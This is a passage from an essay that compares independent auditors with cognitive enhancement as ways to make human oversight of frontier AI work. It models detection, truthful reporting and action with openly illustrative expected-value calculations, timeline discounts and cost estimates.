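AI could also speed up biology. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that systems built only for biotechnology might help, but stress that the outcome is very uncertain. Such systems could shorten the laboratory work, but gene-edited children would still need time to grow up. If the systems cut the development of gene editing from ten years to two, the wait for a gene-edited 22-year-old researcher would fall from about 33 years to 25. Methods for enhancing adults could benefit more, though experiments on people would still take months or years. If general-purpose AI became good enough to transform biology, that would suggest that dangerous AI was close.

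Disasters speed up laws, as the Enron and WorldCom scandals did. In September 2026, alarm about AI led Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to press congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But alarm does not guarantee a law, since the same alarm was not enough to pass the whistleblower bill.

Legislators who act quickly, before they understand a danger, may lock in rules that don't work. Advocates can reduce this risk by drafting a bill, testing its rules on a small scale and finding sponsors before the next incident. Congress could pass Sarbanes-Oxley five weeks after WorldCom's admission because both chambers had already done most of the drafting. But an AI disaster might be too large to learn from, so companies and funders should not wait for one before making the fixes they can agree on by contract.

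## Working out the expected value of each option

A funder who wants to act before the next disaster may have to choose between a reform that could take effect in three years and a biological programme that might achieve more in 25. To compare them on one scale, the funder can calculate for each:

value = gain in P(success) × P(the option works) × P(it arrives in time)

P(success) is the chance that every step in the oversight chain succeeds. Nobody has measured the chances of detection, truthful reporting or action for any overseer of frontier AI, so all the figures below are illustrative. They are useful mainly for showing which inputs change the answer.

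### When incentives bind and when ability binds

In Case A, incentives are the binding constraint. Overseers detect 80 per cent of serious problems but truthfully report only 30 per cent of what they detect, and half of their reports lead to action:

0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.12

In Case B, the binding constraint is ability. Overseers report 80 per cent of what they find and 80 per cent of reports lead to action, but they detect only one serious problem in 20:

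0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.032

Suppose the institutional fix makes auditors independent and cuts misreporting by 80 per cent, as the reform in Gujarat did. Misreporting then falls from 70 to 14 per cent in Case A, which raises truthful reporting to 86 per cent. In Case B it falls from 20 to 4 per cent.

The alternative is strong enhancement that adds 45 IQ points. With a correlation of 0.31 between ability and performance, that would raise detection from 80 to 96 per cent in Case A and from 5 to 24 per cent in Case B. The table gives the chance of success under each option, along with two ceilings that no real programme would reach.

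| | Case A: incentives bind | Case B: ability binds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12% | 3.2% |
| Independent auditors | 34.4% | 3.8% |
| Strong enhancement | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Both | 41.3% | 18.4% |
| Ceiling: perfect reporting and action | 80% | 5% |
| Ceiling: perfect detection | 15% | 64% |

Even with perfect institutions, the success rate cannot exceed the detection rate. Perfect detection could raise it only to the chance of a report times the chance of action, which in Case A is three percentage points above the starting point. A reform could match that gain by cutting misreporting by 11 per cent, so independence would still be the better option if it worked far less well than it did in Gujarat.

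An agency can estimate its own detection rate by planting known faults, and its rate of action from its files. Duflo and colleagues linked 8,627 inspections by Gujarat's pollution board to 4,269 later actions, which ranged from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. This ratio of about one action for every two inspections is a crude guide, since some inspections presumably found nothing wrong and some plants may have received several letters, but most AI overseers could not produce even that ratio. Truthful reporting is the hardest of the three to estimate, because missing reports leave no trace unless someone else finds the same problem.

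### Allowing for delay

An option is worth little if AI becomes dangerous before it takes effect. Let m be the number of years until there is an even chance that failed oversight could be catastrophic. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that the danger has not yet arrived halves every m years, so an option that takes T years keeps this share of its value:

2^(−T/m)

Three years is a reasonable T for independent auditors, since a state law took about two years to go from first bill to taking effect, and enforcement may take another year. For strong enhancement, 25 years is optimistic because it assumes that AI greatly speeds up the development of gene editing. If m is 8, independent auditors keep 77 per cent of their value and enhancement keeps 11 per cent.

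The next table applies this discount to both options, using median dates from four forecasts. The forecasts concern different kinds of advanced AI, so m is only approximate. The gains are in percentage points and assume both options are certain to work.

| Source of the median date | m in years | Case A: independence | Case A: enhancement | Case B: independence | Case B: enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
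| Lifland and colleagues | 1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.0 |
| Scott Alexander | 8 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 16 | 19.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 4.1 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 24 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 5.9 |

In Case A, independence adds more and arrives sooner, so it wins whatever m is. In Case B, enhancement would add 19 times as much but arrive 22 years later. The two are equal when:

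19 × 2^(−22/m) = 1

This gives an m of about 5 years. If the danger is likely to come sooner, independence is the better choice even for overseers whose main problem is ability.

That calculation still treats enhancement as certain to work. If it has only a tenth of the fix's chance of success, the 19 becomes 1.9 and the crossover moves to about 24 years, roughly the expert panel's median. But that median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't raises m to about 31, and enhancement then has a slightly higher expected value.

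The figure of a tenth reflects the large technical and legal obstacles that gene editing on this scale still faces. Institutional fixes can fail too, and only the ratio between the two chances of success matters here.

Other inputs matter less. Replacing the correlation of 0.31 with the low estimate of 0.22 moves the crossover from five years to about six, and the high estimate of 0.51 moves it to about four. Assuming a 33-year wait for enhancement, which is more realistic than 25, moves the crossover from five years to about seven. A funder who can investigate only one number should therefore choose the probability that enhancement would work at all.

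Using a single m can also be misleading. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to two views, one with an m of 2 years and the other with an m of 24. Together they give an even chance of danger within about 5.5 years, and putting 5.5 into the formula gives enhancement a discounted gain of 0.5 points in Case B. The correct method is to calculate the gain under each view and then average, which gives 3 points, almost all of it from the slower view. But if enhancement were a tenth as likely to work, its gain would be 0.3 points, less than the 0.4 from independence.

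The weight each view deserves is a matter of judgement. Todd's rule of thumb is to expect what company leaders predict for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months, which would have worked pretty well over the past 18 months. That favours giving short timelines substantial weight. The formula leaves out any benefits an option brings before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. For example, independent auditors who started work in 2029 could prevent many smaller accidents, which counts in their favour.

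Many agencies will not know which case they are in. Suppose both options are equally likely to work, m is 24, and the chance of being in Case A, where incentives are the main problem, is a. From the last row of the table, independence is then worth 20.5a + 0.59(1 − a) and enhancement is worth 1.2a + 5.9(1 − a). Independence is better if a is more than about 22 per cent. If m is 8, that threshold falls to 5 per cent.

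### What each gain costs

Suppose five frontier developers each commission an audit for $1 million a year. The Gujarat reform raised the average fee by 88 per cent. A similar rise would cost the five developers a total of $4.4 million a year, or $44 million over ten years. Before any discount for delay, that comes to about $2 million per percentage point of success in Case A and $68 million in Case B. Back-checks and the staff to assign auditors would add to the cost, though probably not enough to close a gap of that size.

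Nobody can give a credible price for strong enhancement, but the model implies the most it would be worth paying. In Case B, with an m of 24, enhancement's discounted gain is ten times that of independence, so a funder should be willing to pay up to ten times as much for it as for independence, or $440 million. If enhancement is a tenth as likely to work, the limit drops to $44 million. If m is also 8 instead of 24, the limit drops to about $12 million. The start-up Preventive has already raised more than that just to study embryo editing.

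These limits count only the benefit to AI oversight. Benson-Tilsen expects more capable people to cure diseases and enrich society in other ways, and someone who agrees can reasonably justify most of the cost by those benefits. That would support enhancement in general, but it would not make enhancement a cheap way to get better AI overseers.

In Case B, enhancement also competes more closely with selective hiring than with independence. Choosing the best of ten applicants by an ability test would raise detection from 5 to about 12 per cent and success from 3.2 to 7.8 per cent, perhaps within a year. Even if enhancement were as likely to work as hiring, it would be better only if m exceeded about 17 years. The exception is a field where nearly all the missed faults are too hard for anyone now living to detect, because hiring would then add almost nothing.

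Someone short of political influence or staff time can divide each option's value by how much of that resource it uses instead of by its cost in money, which may change the ranking.

### Why better institutions make ability more valuable

In Case A, strong enhancement adds 2.4 points before auditors become independent and 6.9 points afterwards. The enhanced overseers find the same number of extra problems either way, but their chance of reporting each one truthfully rises from 30 to 86 per cent. Enhancement also makes independence more valuable. In Case B, independence adds 0.6 points for ordinary overseers and 3.1 points for enhanced ones.

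Economists call this complementarity. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models a product's value by multiplying together how well workers perform every task. One bad mistake can therefore ruin the whole product, as the failure of O-ring seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A firm with excellent people in every other post gains the most from an excellent person in the last one, and will bid the most for that person. By the same reasoning, an exceptionally able investigator is worth more to a regulator with honest reporting and the power to act than to one that the industry controls.

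Kremer also considers work done in stages, where a late mistake wastes everything that went before. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and if that was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. Similarly, in an audit, ignoring a report wastes more than missing a fault does, because the analysis and whatever the auditor risked by writing the report are wasted along with the search. This is a reason to have especially dependable people decide whether to act, although oversight bodies tend to think of talent as something investigators need.

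Even though institutional reform and cognitive enhancement complement each other, not every funder needs to support both. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) considers the related problem of how to divide money between preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global and making sure that some people survive. Humanity dies out only if all three defences fail, so the chance of extinction is the product of the three chances of failure. The paper recommends comparing relative changes by asking which of these chances one can halve the most times.

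For the oversight chain, the equivalent is to find the step whose chance of success an option can multiply most. Independence multiplies the chance of success by 2.9 in Case A and 1.2 in Case B, while enhancement multiplies it by 1.2 in Case A and 4.8 in Case B. These factors are the same whichever option comes first. A step that already works well has little room to improve, since an 80 per cent chance of truthful reporting can grow by a quarter at most.

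Strengthening one layer of defence reduces the absolute benefit of strengthening the next, because the layers are backups for one another. By contrast, every step of the oversight chain has to succeed, so improving one step makes it more valuable to improve the others.

Each step also becomes harder to improve as the easy gains run out. At the start of Case A, raising truthful reporting from 30 to 32 per cent makes success 6.7 per cent more likely. After the reform, raising it from 86 to 88 per cent makes success only 2.3 per cent more likely, whereas raising action from 50 to 52 per cent makes it 4 per cent more likely. The next dollar should then go to the last step, perhaps through liability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that a large enough budget should cover all three layers. A small budget, such as $1 million, may run out while the first layer is still the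 best buy.

Institutional fixes can complement one another too. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. An analyst who valued higher wages and more audits separately would have undervalued both. Fixes that depend on each other should be valued as one option.

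### If only the weakest step matters

Multiplying the three chances is correct by definition if each is conditional on success at the step before. The estimate can still be wrong if an option that is assumed to change only one step also changes the others. An agency may also have to measure the three rates separately, on different problems, and then it does not know how they combine. If the same easy problems get through every step, the chance of success equals the lowest of the three rates.

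Under this weakest-link version, Case A starts at 30 per cent. Independence raises it to 50 per cent, where action becomes the limit, and enhancement adds nothing. Case B starts at 5 per cent. Enhancement raises it to 24 per cent, and independence adds nothing. Case B therefore has no crossover, because even late or unlikely enhancement beats an option with no effect. Finding out which constraint binds matters even more in this version, because choosing the wrong option wastes the entire budget.

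*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes weak links of this kind in the economy. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s and are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. But *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links* warns that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than expected, partly because people find substitutes for whatever is scarce.

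AI overseers can also substitute for one another. An employee can disclose what an auditor conceals, and one regulator can act where another does not. If three overseers each have the 12 per cent chance of success in Case A and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 32 per cent (1 − 0.88³), which is nearly as good as making one of them independent. Real overseers would do worse because they often depend on the same company for access and so tend to fail together.

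### When a fix also improves detection

The worked cases assume that independence does not affect detection. In Gujarat, independence probably raised detection too, by getting auditors to take readings they had previously skipped.

How much it adds depends on how far effort can make up for ability. Psychologists long assumed that the two multiply, so that a motivated person of low ability would achieve little. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, using data from roughly 8,500 to 11,300 people, depending on the analysis. They found that the effects of ability and motivation mostly add. Their interaction accounted for only about 9 per cent of the explained variation in job performance, and it did not consistently take the expected form. Vancouver and colleagues disputed the analysis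 in 2021, and Van Iddekinge's team defended it in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*.

The steps of the oversight chain can still be multiplied, because this finding concerns how well one person does one job, and a discovery that is never reported still prevents nothing. The finding does change the detection step in Case B. In corrected estimates, one standard deviation more of either motivation or ability is associated with job performance about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If independence made auditors one standard deviation more motivated, detection would rise from 5 to 9 per cent, and success would be 6.9 per cent instead of 3.8. The crossover would move from about 5 years to 13. If enhancement were a tenth as likely to work, reform would have the higher expected value whatever the value of m.

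That probably overstates the value of the fix. In laboratory tasks, ability accounted for 71 per cent of what the two factors jointly explained, and finding a hidden flaw in a model may be more like a difficult laboratory task than an ordinary job. The Nairobi experiment supports the same conclusion. Where effort does help, though, that benefit should count towards the fix's value.

### Abler people as designers of institutions

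Enhanced people could improve AI oversight without all working as inspectors. Benson-Tilsen argues that a richer and more capable society would have more resources for institutions that monitor AI research, and that its governments would be better at negotiating treaties. He also lists good government as a problem that people must solve in very few attempts, because a country has only one government and it changes slowly.

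Suppose enhanced people designed institutions that halved both misreporting and inaction. In Case A, truthful reporting would rise from 30 to 65 per cent and action from 50 to 75 per cent. With detection at 96 per cent:

0.96 × 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.47

That is a gain of 35 points, compared with 22 for independent auditors, so enhancement could now be the better option even where incentives are the limiting factor. But it would still arrive 22 years later. It would have the higher expected value only if m were more than about 35 years and enhancement were just as likely to work as auditors.

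This assumes that institutions are poor because nobody has thought of better ones, but sometimes a better design is known and not fully adopted. Gujarat's regulator had a tested design and adopted half of it. California's legislators knew how to require outside audits but had to drop them to get a law passed. Benson-Tilsen could answer that winning people over is also a problem of ideas, since he lists persuading almost everyone not to build AGI for a hundred years among the things nobody knows how to do. Even so, people who would lose from a cleverer proposal would still oppose it, and they might hire clever people too.

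### Overseers clever enough to evade the rules

Greater ability could also make overseers better at hiding what they find. In Case A, enhancement raises detection to 96 per cent, but the entire gain disappears if truthful reporting falls from 30 to 25 per cent. In Case B, truthful reporting would have to fall from 80 to 17 per cent before enhanced overseers did no better than ordinary ones. Enhancement is therefore riskiest, and helps least, where incentives are already bad.

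Benson-Tilsen acknowledges part of this danger. He writes that if only a small group had access to enhancement, its members might escape society's rules or drift from society's morals. He expects widespread access to have the opposite effect, because the majority would also become better at restraining the few. But any programme would have to start with a few people, and AI overseers would be tempting early recruits.

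The arithmetic may understate the harm, because it treats a dishonest overseer as merely silent. A very able dishonest overseer could help a company conceal a flaw or persuade a regulator to dismiss an honest colleague's report. Jones argues similarly that weak links limit AI's economic benefits, but that damage to a single link can still do great harm. Safeguards against such dishonesty would need to be in place before enhanced overseers started work, while ordinary people could still test the safeguards.

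### Which step each option moves

To value another option, a planner needs to know which probabilities in the chain it raises or lowers. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence for each option, and several depend on how well the option is designed.

| Option | Detection | Truthful reporting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Rises where auditors had skipped the work | Rises; main effect | Little change |
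| Adversarial audits | Rises; main effect | Rises if pay rewards confirmed faults | Rises only if someone must answer each finding |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Little change | Rises; main effect | Rises if the recipient has power to intervene |
| Liability | Rises, but falls if only knowing about a danger is punishable | Can rise or fall, depending on the rule | Rises; main effect |
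| Staff rotation | Falls while newcomers learn | Rises; main effect | Little change |
| Recruitment, training and AI tools | Rises; main effect | Little change | Little change |
| Stimulants | May rise slightly through better attention | No known effect | No known effect |
| Embryo selection | Rises slightly, from about 2047 | No known effect | No known effect |
| Strong enhancement | Could rise greatly, if it works | Unknown; falls if overseers use their ability to conceal | May rise later, if abler people design better institutions |
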